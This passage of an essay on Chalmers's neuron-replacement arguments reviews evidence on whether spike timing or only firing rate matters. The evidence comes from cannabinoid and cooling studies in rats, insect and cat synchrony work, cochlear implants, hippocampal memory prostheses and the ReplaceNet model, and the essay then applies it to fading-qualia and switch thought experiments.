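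The drugs also weakened three rhythms in the hippocampus: theta (about 4 to 12 cycles per second), gamma (30 to 80) and brief ripples (100 to 200). The more the rhythms weakened, the more synchrony the neurons had lost, but the weakening was not linked to changes in firing rate. The loss of theta was correlated with worse memory. Scientific American's *Marijuana's High Times Not Memorable with Neurons Out of Sync* describes the task, in which rats had learned a series of turns that led to water. After an injection of the drug into a vein, they wandered about, and at the highest doses of CP55940 they never found the right sequence.

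Three years later, Robbe and Buzsáki (2009), in *Alteration of theta timescale dynamics of hippocampal place cells by a cannabinoid*, studied place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The rats had to alternate between two routes with a delay between runs, so they needed to remember which route they had taken last. The cannabinoid CP55940 severely but reversibly impaired their performance. The place cells still mostly fired in the right places, but their spikes were less well coordinated with one another within each theta cycle.

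In an undrugged rat, a place cell fires late in the theta cycle as the rat enters the cell's part of the maze, called its place field, and earlier in each successive cycle as the rat passes through. Neuroscientists call this phase precession. Within each cycle, the cell for a place the rat is about to leave therefore fires before the cell for a place it is just reaching, so the cells fire in the order of their places along the route. If a rat runs at 40 centimetres per second past the centres of two overlapping fields 20 centimetres apart, it passes the second centre half a second after the first, but within one theta cycle the two cells might fire only 25 milliseconds apart.

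The compression may matter for memory because it brings the two cells' spikes close enough together for spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The review *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* lists the 2009 experiment among those in which memory worsened when these sequences broke down.

A drugged place cell resembles a Poisson unit that updates its rate every few hundred milliseconds. Both fire in roughly the right place but not at the right moment in the theta cycle, though the drug weakened phase precession and such a unit would remove it. A jittering unit would disrupt timing less. Shifting the spikes of both cells in the example independently by up to 25 milliseconds either way would put them in the wrong order about one time in eight. When researchers added moderate jitter to recordings, individual cells kept their phase precession but the sequences became less common.

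The same review describes a dispute over whether the sequences require cells to coordinate. Chadwick and colleagues showed that a model in which each cell follows its own rule for place and phase, with no direct interaction, reproduces many of the findings, including the effect of jitter. If they are right, a replacement unit would need to follow the theta rhythm but would not need to copy its neighbours' exact spike times. A unit with a window of 10 or 20 milliseconds could follow the rhythm fairly well.

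The cannabinoid results count against a unit that matches only the firing rate averaged over a second, but they don't clearly require millisecond timing. A theta cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds, which is close to the length of a 100-millisecond window. The drugs also weakened ripples, whose cycles last only 5 to 10 milliseconds, but we can't tell from these data how much of the memory loss came from each rhythm.

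### Why unchanged average rates are not enough

*High times for memory* (Soltesz and Staley, 2006), a commentary on the 2006 experiment, states that cannabinoids desynchronized neurons without affecting average firing rates. This is slightly stronger than the original claim of a marginal effect, and the Scientific American account reports that some cells became more active. A population's average rate can also stay the same while the rates of individual neurons change. If 50 neurons went from 2 spikes per second to 3 and another 50 went from 3 to 2, the average would remain 2.5, but every neuron would have the wrong rate. Even a neuron that kept its own average would not count as rate-matched if it no longer fired more when its usual stimulus appeared.

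A later experiment with THC had a similar result. Sandler, Fetterhoff and colleagues (2017), in *Cannabinoids disrupt memory encoding by functionally isolating hippocampal CA1 from CA3*, studied six rats that saw one of two levers, waited, and then had to press the other one. A dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight lowered their scores by about 12 percentage points, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Average firing rates with and without THC did not differ significantly in CA3 or CA1, two successive stages of the hippocampus, either over the whole session or around the time of the first lever.

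But the share of neurons that fired preferentially when the first lever appeared fell by about 13%. Some of these neurons lost their preference altogether. This is a change in firing rate, although it does not show up in an average over the session. Rats with greater losses tended to perform worse, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The effect on timing was also much smaller than in the earlier work. Theta rhythm in the CA1 spike trains fell by only 2.5%, and the size of the fall did not predict how badly a rat's memory suffered. This weakens the case that cannabinoids harm memory by disrupting theta. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different tasks and the strongest timing result came from CP55940, not THC. But a cannabinoid can evidently impair memory without much change in the usual measures of spike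 timing.

To look for another cause, Sandler and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each CA1 neuron's spikes from the spikes of CA3 neurons and from the CA1 neuron's own recent firing. Under THC, a CA3 neuron's spikes helped predict a CA1 neuron's spikes in about 9% fewer pairs. Feedback excitation within CA1 increased slightly, and rats with a larger increase had worse memory. The researchers suggest that THC partly cut CA1 off from CA3 while extra excitation inside CA1 kept its firing rates up. A rate-matched unit would still follow at least the rates of its CA3 inputs.

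### What else cannabinoids change

Cannabinoids alter the connections between neurons as well as the timing of spikes. Activating CB1 receptors, the main target of these drugs in the hippocampus, reduces how much chemical messenger a neuron releases when it fires. Sandler and colleagues note that this weakens both excitatory and inhibitory synapses, and that cannabinoids also affect other receptors, mitochondria and astrocytes, which support neurons. A neuron under the drug could fire at the right moments and still affect its neighbours too weakly. The units in the thought experiment scramble spike times but don't change how strongly each spike affects neighbouring neurons.

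The drugs also act outside the hippocampus. *Dysfunctional prefrontal cortical network activity and interactions following cannabinoid receptor activation* reports that CP55940 weakened gamma rhythms in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, as well, and disrupted the theta rhythm that links the two regions. These changes coincided with less accurate performance on a spatial memory task, and some prefrontal neurons no longer showed their normal activity during the task. The rats' poor memory could therefore have come from the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex or the connection between them.

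In part of the 2006 work, according to Scientific American, researchers injected CP55940 directly into the brains of three rats, and the neurons fired as much as before but lost their coordination. This suggests that the drug can disrupt timing by acting in the brain itself, but the magazine describes memory failures only after injections into a vein.

The drug caused the memory loss, since the rats performed well without it and Robbe and Buzsáki found that the deficit wore off. The idea that it did so by disrupting timing is an inference from the correlation between theta and memory in the 2006 experiment. A cleaner intervention would change timing in one circuit without affecting the synapses.

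### Cooling the septum

The medial septum, a small region deep in the front of the brain, helps drive the hippocampus's theta rhythm. Researchers can slow the rhythm by cooling the septum. Petersen and Buzsáki (2020) found in *Cooling of medial septum reveals theta phase lag coordination of hippocampal cell assemblies* that rats made more errors in a maze when the septum was cold, although their hippocampal neurons still fired at the usual places in the maze.

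According to the review *Skipping ahead*, cooling the septum made theta slower and weaker but disrupted the firing order of place cells less than shutting the septum down completely. Neighbouring place cells still fired the same fraction of a theta cycle apart, so the gap between them grew in milliseconds. For example, if theta slowed from 8 to 7 cycles per second, the gap between two cells that fired a fifth of a cycle apart would grow from 25 to about 29 milliseconds.

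Cooling differs from random scrambling because it keeps the spikes in order. It is more like the change of speed that Chalmers discusses, except that he slows a whole system, while cooling slows one rhythm and leaves much of the brain at its usual pace. Other regions may then receive hippocampal spikes at unsuitable times. Neurons in the lateral septum, the hippocampus's most prominent target below the cortex, fire at different points in the theta cycle depending on where the animal is. The review *Linking temporal coordination of hippocampal activity to memory function* describes how researchers can decode the animal's position from the timing of those spikes. This shows that the timing carries over to the lateral septum, but not that the animal uses it to navigate.

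Cooling also weakened theta, so the errors could have come from the rhythm being weaker rather than slower. But cooling avoids the cannabinoids' direct effect on synapses throughout the brain.

When researchers completely shut down the medial septum, hippocampal sequences weakened even though individual cells kept their phase precession. Checking each cell separately would have missed much of the damage, just as checking each Poisson unit separately would miss lost synchrony.

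### Honeybees and similar odours

Honeybees provide a more local test. Their smell signals first reach the antennal lobe, where projection neurons pass them on to the rest of the brain. *Olfactory coding in honeybees* explains that odours make these neurons synchronize at about 30 cycles per second, probably through feedback from nearby inhibitory neurons. The drug picrotoxin blocks much of this inhibition. When Stopfer and colleagues injected it into the antennal lobes in 1997, the bees got worse at telling chemically similar odours apart but could still distinguish dissimilar ones.

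This is roughly what we would expect if both rates and timing carried information. Very different odours excite different sets of neurons, so a bee can tell them apart by which neurons are active. Similar odours excite nearly the same set, so differences in timing may be needed to separate them. A bee with rate-matched units in its antennal lobe might therefore still tell lemon from vanilla but confuse two almost identical alcohols.

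Neurons further along the pathway seem to use the synchrony. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, a review that notes how few experiments on synchrony go beyond correlation, reports that picrotoxin also made later neurons in insects respond less selectively to odours. *Synaptic Learning Rules and Sparse Coding in a Model Sensory System* offers one possible explanation. In its simulations, two similar odours at first produced largely overlapping responses in the next brain area. The modellers then studied how synapses sensitive to spike timing could use differences in synchrony to separate the responses.

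Picrotoxin may change more than timing, however. *Gain modulation and odor concentration invariance in early olfactory networks* reports that the receptors it blocks help synchronize honeybee projection neurons and also affect how they respond to odours. In hawkmoths, Lei, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic and Network Mechanisms Constrain Neural Synchrony in the Moth Antennal Lobe*, found that picrotoxin reduced the neurons' activity and lengthened the pause after each strong response. The drug may act differently in bees, but if it lowered their firing rates too, weaker signals could explain part of their difficulty with similar odours. The bee experiment confined the drug to the right place better than the cannabinoid work did, but there is weaker evidence that it left firing rates unchanged.

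### Synchrony and what an animal sees

Recordings can avoid the side effects of drugs if perception changes while the stimulus stays the same. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see the two alternately, although both eyes keep sending signals. Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues (1997), in *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception in interocular rivalry*, studied this rivalry in awake cats that had squinted since early in life. Most neurons in the visual cortex of such a cat respond to only one eye, so the researchers knew which picture each was responding to.

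Each eye saw a pattern moving in a different direction, and the cat's eye movements showed which one it was following. Once both patterns were present, neurons that responded to the pattern the cat still saw became more synchronous, while those that responded to the other became less synchronous. Firing rates did not change in either group.

Replacing the neurons in both groups with independent rate-matched units would keep the firing rates but remove the synchrony, and of the two, only synchrony distinguished the seen pattern from the unseen one. If later areas select the more synchronous signal, the cat might switch between the patterns more often, or follow neither for long.

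But synchrony could also be a result of the choice. Another area might select one eye's picture, perhaps through attention, and make the neurons for that picture fire together. Scrambling their spikes would then remove a sign of the selection without changing what the cat saw. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change the synchrony of one eye's neurons while keeping their firing rate fixed, as others did with slow fluctuations in monkeys, and see which picture the cat's eyes followed. Even if the result were clear, they would still have to infer the cat's experience from its eye movements.

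The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, looked for synchrony in people who could plainly see images on a screen. One of the theories tested predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as an image remained visible. The consortium found no such sustained synchrony, even though activity in some of these areas did last as long as the image. This is evidence against the idea that experience needs steady, large-scale synchrony between those areas. It is weaker evidence about the kind of synchrony seen in the cats, because the recordings pick up the combined activity of many neurons and could miss a few neurons briefly firing together.

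Recordings from single human neurons are rare because they require electrodes inside the brain, which surgeons implant in some people with epilepsy for medical reasons. Azvolinsky's *The Cellular Hallmarks of Consciousness* describes a University of Bonn study in which such patients watched briefly flashed images and said whether they had seen them. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for long-term memory, fired more weakly and later when a patient had not seen the image.

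Here rate and timing changed together, so we can't tell from the result which of them matters. A weaker response often starts later anyway. The delay also applies to the whole response, not to the exact timing of spikes within it. A unit that jittered each spike by up to 25 milliseconds would preserve the average delay, while a Poisson unit with a one-second window would blur the timing of both early and late responses.

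### Vibrations in the touch cortex

*Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex* separates rate and timing more cleanly and includes something close to a rate-matched unit. The researchers recorded 211 neurons in three areas of monkeys' touch cortex while vibrating the skin of the hand at 50 to 800 cycles per second. Stronger vibrations produced higher firing rates. Their frequency barely affected the rate, and with simple vibrations the effect was significant in only 3% of neurons. But many neurons tended to fire at a fixed point in the vibration cycle, some even at 800 cycles per second.

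At that frequency a cycle lasts 1.25 milliseconds. A jittering unit that spread spikes over 50 milliseconds would scatter them across 40 cycles, and even a unit that matched the spike count every 10 milliseconds could put a spike anywhere within eight cycles. The timing window that engineers could safely use for a visual cortex would be far too coarse here.

To test whether this precise timing is related to how vibrations feel, the researchers asked people to rate how different the two complex vibrations in each pair felt. They then predicted the ratings from the spikes recorded in the monkeys' neurons. Firing rates alone accounted for 41% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the intervals between spikes raised this to 67%. When they replaced the recorded spikes with Poisson spikes that followed the same rises and falls in rate, the predictions were no better than those from rates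 alone. Poisson units would therefore have lost the extra information about how the vibrations felt.

This is still only a correlation, and it is between two species. The researchers say that better evidence would be finding, within the same animal, that perception varied from trial to trial with the precision of its spikes. They also report that for slow flutter, below about 50 cycles per second, firing rates predict judgments of frequency better than spike timing does. This fits the earlier finding that monkeys judged irregular pulses almost as well as regular ones.

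Precise timing also becomes less common as signals move through the cortex. In area 3b, 86% of neurons fired with some fixed timing relative to the vibration, compared with 43% in area 1 and 3% in area 2. If later stages still distinguish a 200 Hz vibration from a 400 Hz one, most of them probably do it by other means, such as which neurons fire. In that case, Poisson units in area 2 might not change how the vibration feels, while the same units in area 3b would make it much harder to tell one vibration from another.

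## Devices that have stood in for neurons

The cochlear implant is the most widely used device that takes over a job living cells used to do. Over a million people have received one, and the standard design discards most of the fine timing of sound.

### How a cochlear implant handles timing

In a healthy ear, about 3,500 inner hair cells convert vibrations in the cochlea into signals for the auditory nerve. Each nerve fibre responds best to a particular frequency and also tends to fire in time with the sound. Rosskothen-Kuhl and Schnupp (2026), in *Rethinking Cochlear Implants*, illustrate this with recordings from 42 nerve fibres in a cat that heard an artificial vowel repeating 80 times per second. Fibres all along the cochlea fired in step with the vowel, even those tuned to 10,000 cycles per second. The brain could therefore work out the pitch from the intervals between spikes as well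 as from which fibres were active.

Most people with severe deafness have lost many of their hair cells. A cochlear implant bypasses these cells with a row of 12 to 24 electrodes, which surgeons insert into the cochlea to stimulate the nerve fibres directly. The implant replaces sensory cells rather than neurons, but it determines when the first neurons in the pathway fire.

A cochlear implant's processor divides sound into frequency bands, one for each electrode. In each band it keeps the envelope, the relatively slow rise and fall in the sound's strength, and discards the fine structure, the fast vibration within it. Each electrode delivers pulses at a fixed rate, most often 900 to 1,500 per second, and the envelope sets the strength of each pulse. The electrodes take turns so that their currents don't interfere.

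The device times its pulses by its own clock, independently of the sound. At 900 pulses per second, a peak in the sound can fall more than half a millisecond from the nearest pulse. The nerve's spikes follow the pulses, so they carry slow changes in the sound's strength but not its fine timing.

This makes an implant somewhat like a rate-matched unit with a short window, but nobody designed it to reproduce each nerve fibre's firing rate, and it doesn't scatter spikes independently. A healthy hair cell connects to about a dozen fibres, only some of which fire on each cycle of a sound, at slightly different moments. An electrical pulse tends to make all the nearby fibres fire at once, so their spikes are too closely synchronised with each other, as well as poorly aligned with the sound.

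### What implant users keep and lose

Many cochlear implant users understand speech well in quiet. The review *Cochlear implantation outcomes in adults* (2020) gives an average of 54% correct for single-syllable words, based on 2,798 people in 46 articles. Sentences are easier because context helps, and *Cochlear implantation in patients with inner ear schwannomas* (2024) cites an average of 74% for them. Most users need months of practice to reach this level, so these scores show what a brain can learn to do with such signals. The person in the thought experiment would have had no practice on the day of the operation, and we can't infer from the scores how well they would cope at first.

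Music perception suffers more. *Behavioral and Subjective Music Perception and Appreciation in Adults* (Fowler-Brookman and Warner-Czyz, 2026) compared 10 implant users with 20 people with typical hearing.

| | Implant users | Typical hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pitch difference they could hear | 2.1 semitones | 0.7 semitones |
| Familiar melodies recognized, without their rhythm | 44% | 82% |
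| Instruments identified | 52% | 88% |
| Own rating of their musical abilities, out of 100 | 54 | 80 |

Ten users is a small sample, but *Perfecting Sensory Restoration and the Unmet Need for Personalized Medicine* (2025) describes an earlier test of 48 users that found an even larger gap for melodies, 25% against 87%. Implant users did nearly as well as people with typical hearing on a rhythm task, scoring 79% against 84%, in research that Fowler-Brookman and Warner-Czyz cite. This fits how the processor works, since it keeps the envelope, and the beats of a tune are slow enough to show up there.

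Locating sounds is the most demanding use of timing. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and the brainstem compares when spikes arrive from each ear. People with typical hearing can usually detect a difference as small as 25 to 70 microseconds (millionths of a second). Rosskothen-Kuhl and Schnupp compiled results from 44 people with two cochlear implants, for whom the median was 258 microseconds. By a standard approximation for an average head, a difference of 258 microseconds corresponds to a sound about 30 degrees to one side, compared with 3 to 8 degrees for typical hearing.

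Even a timing-exact unit, as defined so far, might not be precise enough for comparing when a sound reaches each ear. The largest delay between the ears, for a sound directly to one side, is only about 650 microseconds, so an error of one millisecond would exceed it. If many units made independent errors, the brain might be able to average some of them out, but it can't do that with an implant because all the fibres near an electrode share the same error.

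In everyday use, the two processors also run on separate clocks. At 1,000 pulses per second, the delay between a pulse in one ear and the nearest pulse in the other can be anything from 0 to 500 microseconds, wherever the sound comes from, and it drifts over time.

Cochlear implant users notice that something is missing. *Beyond speech perception* (2026) reports that about a third stop listening to music after receiving an implant. *Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users* (2025) describes people who hear music as discordant or as noise. As in the experiments on human touch nerves, people's reports changed when the signals changed.

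Hearing with a cochlear implant differs from normal hearing in more than spike timing. Current spreads through the fluid in the cochlea, so users can often distinguish only about eight places along it, or perhaps 12 to 16 with better-positioned electrodes. The range between the faintest and strongest usable pulses is 8 to 20 decibels, compared with about 120 in normal hearing. Years of deafness may also have changed the user's brain. Units that kept each neuron's firing rate would cause none of these problems, so a person with such units in the auditory nerve might enjoy music more than an implant user does.

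Computer models are one way to separate these causes. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (2025) trained artificial neural networks to recognize words and locate sounds from simulated nerve responses to an implant. The networks located sounds poorly because the timing differences between the ears were missing. The spread of current and poorly chosen current levels affected word recognition. This supports the idea that timing is the main problem for locating sounds but not for recognizing speech, at least in a system that has learned to use the signal as well as possible.

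### Restoring the timing

Precisely timed pulses don't solve the problem, at least in people who have used ordinary implants for years, so discarded timing can't be the only cause. The 258-microsecond median already comes from laboratory tests that bypassed the users' processors and timed each pulse precisely.

Pitch shows the same pattern. *Limitations on Temporal Processing by Cochlear Implant Users* (Carlyon, Deeks and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of seven research groups. Even with perfectly regular pulses on a single electrode, users typically hear a difference in pitch only when the pulse rate changes by 5 to 20%, while people with typical hearing can detect a change of less than 1% in a low pure tone. For most users, raising the rate above about 300 pulses per second no longer raises the pitch.

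Part of the reason may be that the pulses reach the wrong fibres. When people with typical hearing listen to clicks filtered so that only the timing conveys pitch, they need a pitch change of 5 to 10% to hear a difference, about the same as the best implant users. The brain seems to use timing best when it arrives through the fibres that would normally carry it. Replacement units have an advantage here because each one takes over the connections of a particular neuron.

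The groups broadly agree that the auditory nerve isn't the limiting factor, because it follows electrical pulses even more precisely than sound. The excessive synchrony may cause problems in the brainstem, perhaps by triggering too much inhibition, and several groups suggest adding jitter to the pulses. Scattering the spikes silenced the neuron in the earlier toy model, but a little scatter might help here because it is part of the normal pattern.

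The groups disagree about how much the brain's experience with implants matters. Rosskothen-Kuhl and Schnupp think users learn to ignore fine timing because their processors have made it misleading. Their main evidence comes from 16 rats that were deaf from soon after birth and received two implants as young adults. They had never used an ordinary processor. With precisely timed pulses, the rats could detect timing differences of 35 microseconds on average, about as well as rats with normal hearing.

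In a further experiment, the researchers set timing and loudness in conflict. When the pulses were simultaneous in both ears but 4 decibels stronger on the left, rats chose the right side 34% of the time. When the right ear's pulses came 80 microseconds early and the left's were still stronger, they chose the right side 59% of the time. Random delays of several hundred microseconds could therefore easily outweigh the loudness differences that implants do convey, and a brain that learned to ignore the delays would locate sounds better.

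The explanation is plausible, but a decisive test would compare similar animals with and without long exposure to misleading pulses, and that work is still under way. Humans also spend far longer deaf than these rats did. People who lost their hearing as adults had years of normal experience with timing, yet their average threshold is still about 270 microseconds. If the explanation is right, someone in the thought experiment who lived with rate-matched units for years might learn to ignore spike timing, and might not recover immediately if surgeons then installed timing-exact units.

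MED-EL sells cochlear implant processors that time the pulses on up to four low-frequency electrodes to the fine structure of the sound, with a precision of 100 to 333 microseconds. In one group of children who became deaf early, half of those with this system could detect timing differences between the ears well below 1,000 microseconds, while none of those without it could detect any. Other benefits have been modest. One comparison found a statistically insignificant improvement in locating sounds, and *A Concert-Based Study on Melodic Contour Identification among Varied Hearing Profiles* (2024) cites earlier work in which the system made no significant difference to music perception.

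Rosskothen-Kuhl and Schnupp attribute the small gains to the limited precision and the small number of electrodes. Their group has a stake in the question, since it acknowledges funding from MED-EL in *Neurophysiological sensitivity to envelope and pulse timing interaural time differences* (2026). Choosing the electrodes differently might also help. Borjigin, Dennison and colleagues found in *Best Cochlear Locations for Delivering Interaural Timing Cues in Electric Hearing* (2025) that the places where implant users are most sensitive to timing can lie anywhere along the cochlea, not just at the low-frequency end.

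### Hippocampal memory prostheses

A hippocampal memory prosthesis comes closer to replacing neurons in the brain. It records spikes in one part of the hippocampus, usually CA3, predicts how the next part, CA1, should respond, and stimulates CA1 accordingly. Ordinary deep brain stimulation, by contrast, typically repeats a fixed pattern (*Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, 2018).

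The model predicts a spike when a simulated voltage crosses a threshold, much as in a real neuron. According to *Memory Prosthesis* (2019), it also includes the after-effects of the neuron's recent spikes and some random noise. Researchers first fit the model to recordings so that it learns how the CA1 neurons usually respond to different patterns in CA3.

*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (2014) describes how the developers check the model's fit. The model gives a probability of firing at each moment, and a statistical test compares these probabilities with the spikes that actually occurred. Suppose the model gives a 5% chance of a spike in each of 100 milliseconds, and the neuron fires in five of them. The match is good, but if the model generated its own spikes, they would probably fall in different milliseconds. A device can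 therefore pass the test without reproducing exact spike timing.

The effect on behaviour can still be large. Researchers chemically disrupted the connection between CA3 and CA1 in rats that had learned to remember one item and later choose the other. With the device, the rats chose correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 50% without it.

*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports that the model accurately predicted CA1 spikes from CA3 activity in eight patients with epilepsy. Researchers stimulated each patient's hippocampus with a pattern derived from trials on which that patient had remembered successfully. These patterns worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (2022) extends the approach to patients with a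 history of head impact or brain injury.

The random stimulation is the most useful part for judging rate-matched units because the patients received the same amount of stimulation in both cases, but its arrangement affected their memory. This suggests that a replacement for CA3's input to CA1 would have to do more than deliver the right number of pulses.

Comparing predicted stimulation with random stimulation doesn't show how precise the timing has to be, because a random pattern can differ from the predicted one by tens or hundreds of milliseconds and may also activate different groups of neurons. A fairer test would keep the predicted pattern on each electrode and shift every pulse by 5 milliseconds, then 10, then 25, to find the shift at which the benefit disappears. The patients still had their own hippocampal neurons, so the device added spikes to living activity instead of replacing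 the cells that produced it. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) describes memory prostheses as still largely exploratory.

### Replacing half of a neuron culture

In *ReplaceNet* (2023), Hwang, Hwang and colleagues tried to match individual neurons. They grew neurons from the hippocampus of rat embryos on a chip with 60 electrodes and recorded their spikes for 10 minutes every 12 hours over 10 days. They then built an artificial network of 60 simple spiking units, one for each electrode, that updated every millisecond.

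During training, the researchers strengthened a unit's connections when its counterpart fired and the unit didn't, and weakened them when the unit fired at the wrong time. They trained the network on 15 recordings and tested it on the other five. They replaced up to half of the recorded neurons with artificial units, which received spikes from the other recorded neurons and from each other. A small circuit board could calculate each millisecond's spikes in less than 30 microseconds, fast enough to keep up with living cells.

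The researchers scored how closely the artificial spikes matched the recorded ones, with 1 as a perfect match. With no neurons replaced, every unit received only recorded spikes, and the average score was about 0.76 to 0.79, depending on the training method. The score fell as they replaced more neurons, because one unit's errors became inputs to other units, but it stayed above 0.72 with half the neurons replaced. The units also fired in bursts at about the same times as the neurons they replaced.

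A score of 0.72 sounds like 72% of the spikes in the right places, but it means something else. To calculate it, the researchers replace each spike with a bell curve and add the curves up, which turns each spike train into a smooth line. The score is

C = (s_d · s_o) / (|s_d| × |s_o|)

Here s_d is the smoothed recording and s_o is the smoothed output of the artificial unit. The top of the fraction measures how much the two lines overlap, and the bottom corrects for their size. For two single spikes d milliseconds apart, smoothed with curves of width σ, this becomes

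C = e^(−d² / 4σ²)

The result depends heavily on σ, the width of the curves. Wider curves give higher scores because they blur away differences in timing, as *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2012) explains. Hwang and colleagues don't state the width they used. Other studies, including *A Computational Study of Spike Time Reliability* (2013), have used 20 milliseconds. At that width, a single spike could be 23 milliseconds late and still score 0.72, compared with only 2.3 milliseconds late at a width of 2 milliseconds.

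The 25-millisecond jittering unit from earlier shows how much the width matters. If its spikes are far apart, it would score about 0.88 with a width of 20 milliseconds and 0.14 with a width of 2, so a unit designed to scramble spike timing could score better than ReplaceNet or far worse. The score also doesn't distinguish between misplaced and missing spikes. If the curves were narrow, a unit that placed 72% of its spikes perfectly and the rest nowhere near a real one would also score about 0.72. In either case, ReplaceNet falls far short of a unit that reproduces spike timing exactly.

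Hwang and colleagues replaced neurons only in recordings. They assumed that electrical stimulation could pass the artificial spikes back to the culture, but no living neuron received them. The remaining neurons fired exactly as they had in the original recording, however many mistakes the artificial units made, and so kept supplying correct input. In a living culture, those mistakes would have affected the remaining neurons too and could have spread further. The test therefore presupposed what Chalmers needs for his reply to Searle, that the remaining neurons go on doing what they would have done anyway.

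Some artificial neurons have driven living tissue directly. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes a device by Gerasimova and colleagues in which an electronic component that behaves somewhat like a synapse connects two artificial neurons. The device's output evoked field potentials in the tissue. A field potential is the combined electrical response of many cells, so it can't show whether each cell fired at the right moment.

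### The circuits that produce reports

When an implant user says that a violin sounds like noise, the device has changed the signals reaching the brain, but the user's own neurons still make the judgment and put it into words. The answers of patients with memory prostheses also depended on many circuits without artificial parts, and neuron cultures can't report anything.

Joe, Chalmers's halfway case, has chips in his senses and in the circuits he uses to judge and describe the basketball game. If those chips were rate-matched units, an odd report could mean that his experience had changed, or that the units had garbled his description of a normal experience. None of these devices has replaced neurons in those circuits, so we can't learn from their users' reports whether a person with rate-matched units there would describe the game normally.

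## What the replacement arguments show about a rate-matched brain

If surgeons gave Joe rate-matched units throughout his brain, including in the circuits he uses to judge and describe the basketball game, the implications of Chalmers's arguments for his experience would depend on how his behavioural dispositions changed. They might change a great deal, slightly or not at all, depending largely on the units. Units that matched only the spike count for each second would flatten the brief peaks of activity that mice rely on to see a faint patch, so Joe could hardly follow the ball. If the units matched the count for every few milliseconds, he might behave as he always had.

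### If Joe behaves very differently

If Joe slurs his words, loses track of the score and says that the crowd has gone quiet, his organization must have changed at any grain fine enough to determine his behaviour, so he isn't a functional isomorph of the original person. But Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that systems with different organizations have different experiences. For example, someone whose lip is numb after seeing the dentist also slurs their words, but the game looks the same to them as before.

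Joe's remark about the crowd is still evidence, just as a patient's report of pain is evidence for a doctor. Its strength depends on whether he can still reason clearly. The premise about accurate judgement covers only rational subjects, and Chalmers allows that people with impaired belief-forming mechanisms might believe almost anything. If Joe is not confused, he may be right that the crowd sounds quieter. His experience could then fade without the strange error that makes the original story hard to believe.

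A large change in behaviour would also be hard to attribute to timing alone. In the toy model, scrambling the inputs nearly silenced the receiving neuron. If Joe's cortex fell silent, he would presumably lose consciousness, but his neurons' firing rates would have changed too. Isolating the effect of timing would require a network match, in which every neuron keeps its firing rate.

Gradual replacement could also leave behaviour unchanged at first and change it greatly by the end, just as the toy neuron kept firing until surgeons had replaced more than 80 of its inputs. If Joe's dispositions stayed the same until units made up 30% of his brain, Chalmers's arguments would cover only the systems up to that point.

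### If his behaviour stays exactly the same

For Chalmers's principle to apply, Joe must share the original person's organization at some grain that determines behaviour, not just their behavioural dispositions. A network match would ensure this if rates over the chosen window determine what a person does. The window could differ between brain areas, because Chalmers's definition gives each part its own set of possible states. A neuron in area 3b might need a separate state for every millisecond, while one in the visual cortex might need only a spike count for every 20 milliseconds.

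The fading argument then applies as before. Anyone who finds it unbelievable that Joe is wrong about his experience when the chips reproduce his neurons' firing exactly should find it just as unbelievable when they scramble spike timing, because his judgement is equally intact.

The argument does not require silicon, which Chalmers uses only as an example. The replacements could be living neurons that fire at the wrong moments. Mogensen's reply relied on the claim that, as neurons are replaced, it becomes unclear whether the activity in Joe's head still counts as brain activity. With living replacements it clearly counts throughout, so that objection does not apply.

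Someone who thinks experience depends on timing could adapt the reply. Mogensen illustrates his view with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's idea that conscious experience involves a brain-wide assembly of neurons, which Mogensen describes as synchronized and integrated. "Synchronized" is also vague, so halfway through the series it might be indeterminate whether Joe still has the original experience. Mogensen could say that Joe definitely has no other experience, because the pattern of activity never changes, but independent rate-matched units change the pattern a little at every step. A half-synchronized pattern might support a paler experience, and then Joe would again be seeing pink and calling it red.

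Timing might also make it easier to believe that experience disappears suddenly. Mogensen discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. One such level is H = 0, and the other stable one is given by

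H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2

When L is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, this level drops only to about 0.71. Below −0.25 the level no longer exists, and vividness falls to zero. If L stood instead for the share of neurons with normal timing, replacing one more neuron could end a fairly vivid experience, even though the underlying law has no jump in it.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez offer no positive reason to think vividness follows such an equation. He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero. This second objection seems less damaging, because if the fall took half a second, Joe would be badly wrong about his experience only for that long, which is much easier to accept than years of error. The fall would also have to leave every firing rate unchanged.

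### A switch between exact and scrambled timing

Chalmers's switch compares two circuits made of different materials. To test timing instead, surgeons could replace the small area on which a person's colour experience mostly depends with two silicon circuits that have the same chips and wiring. One circuit would reproduce the exact timing of the original neurons' spikes, while the other would match only their firing rates.

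Suppose an apple looks red to the person when the timing-exact circuit is connected and blue when the rate-matched one is. Since the person's behavioural dispositions stay the same, they would again have to miss the change while looking at the apple. If that is incredible, the apple's apparent colour can't have changed. Doubts about silicon don't weaken this argument, since both circuits are silicon, and both could be made of living neurons if a sceptic insisted.

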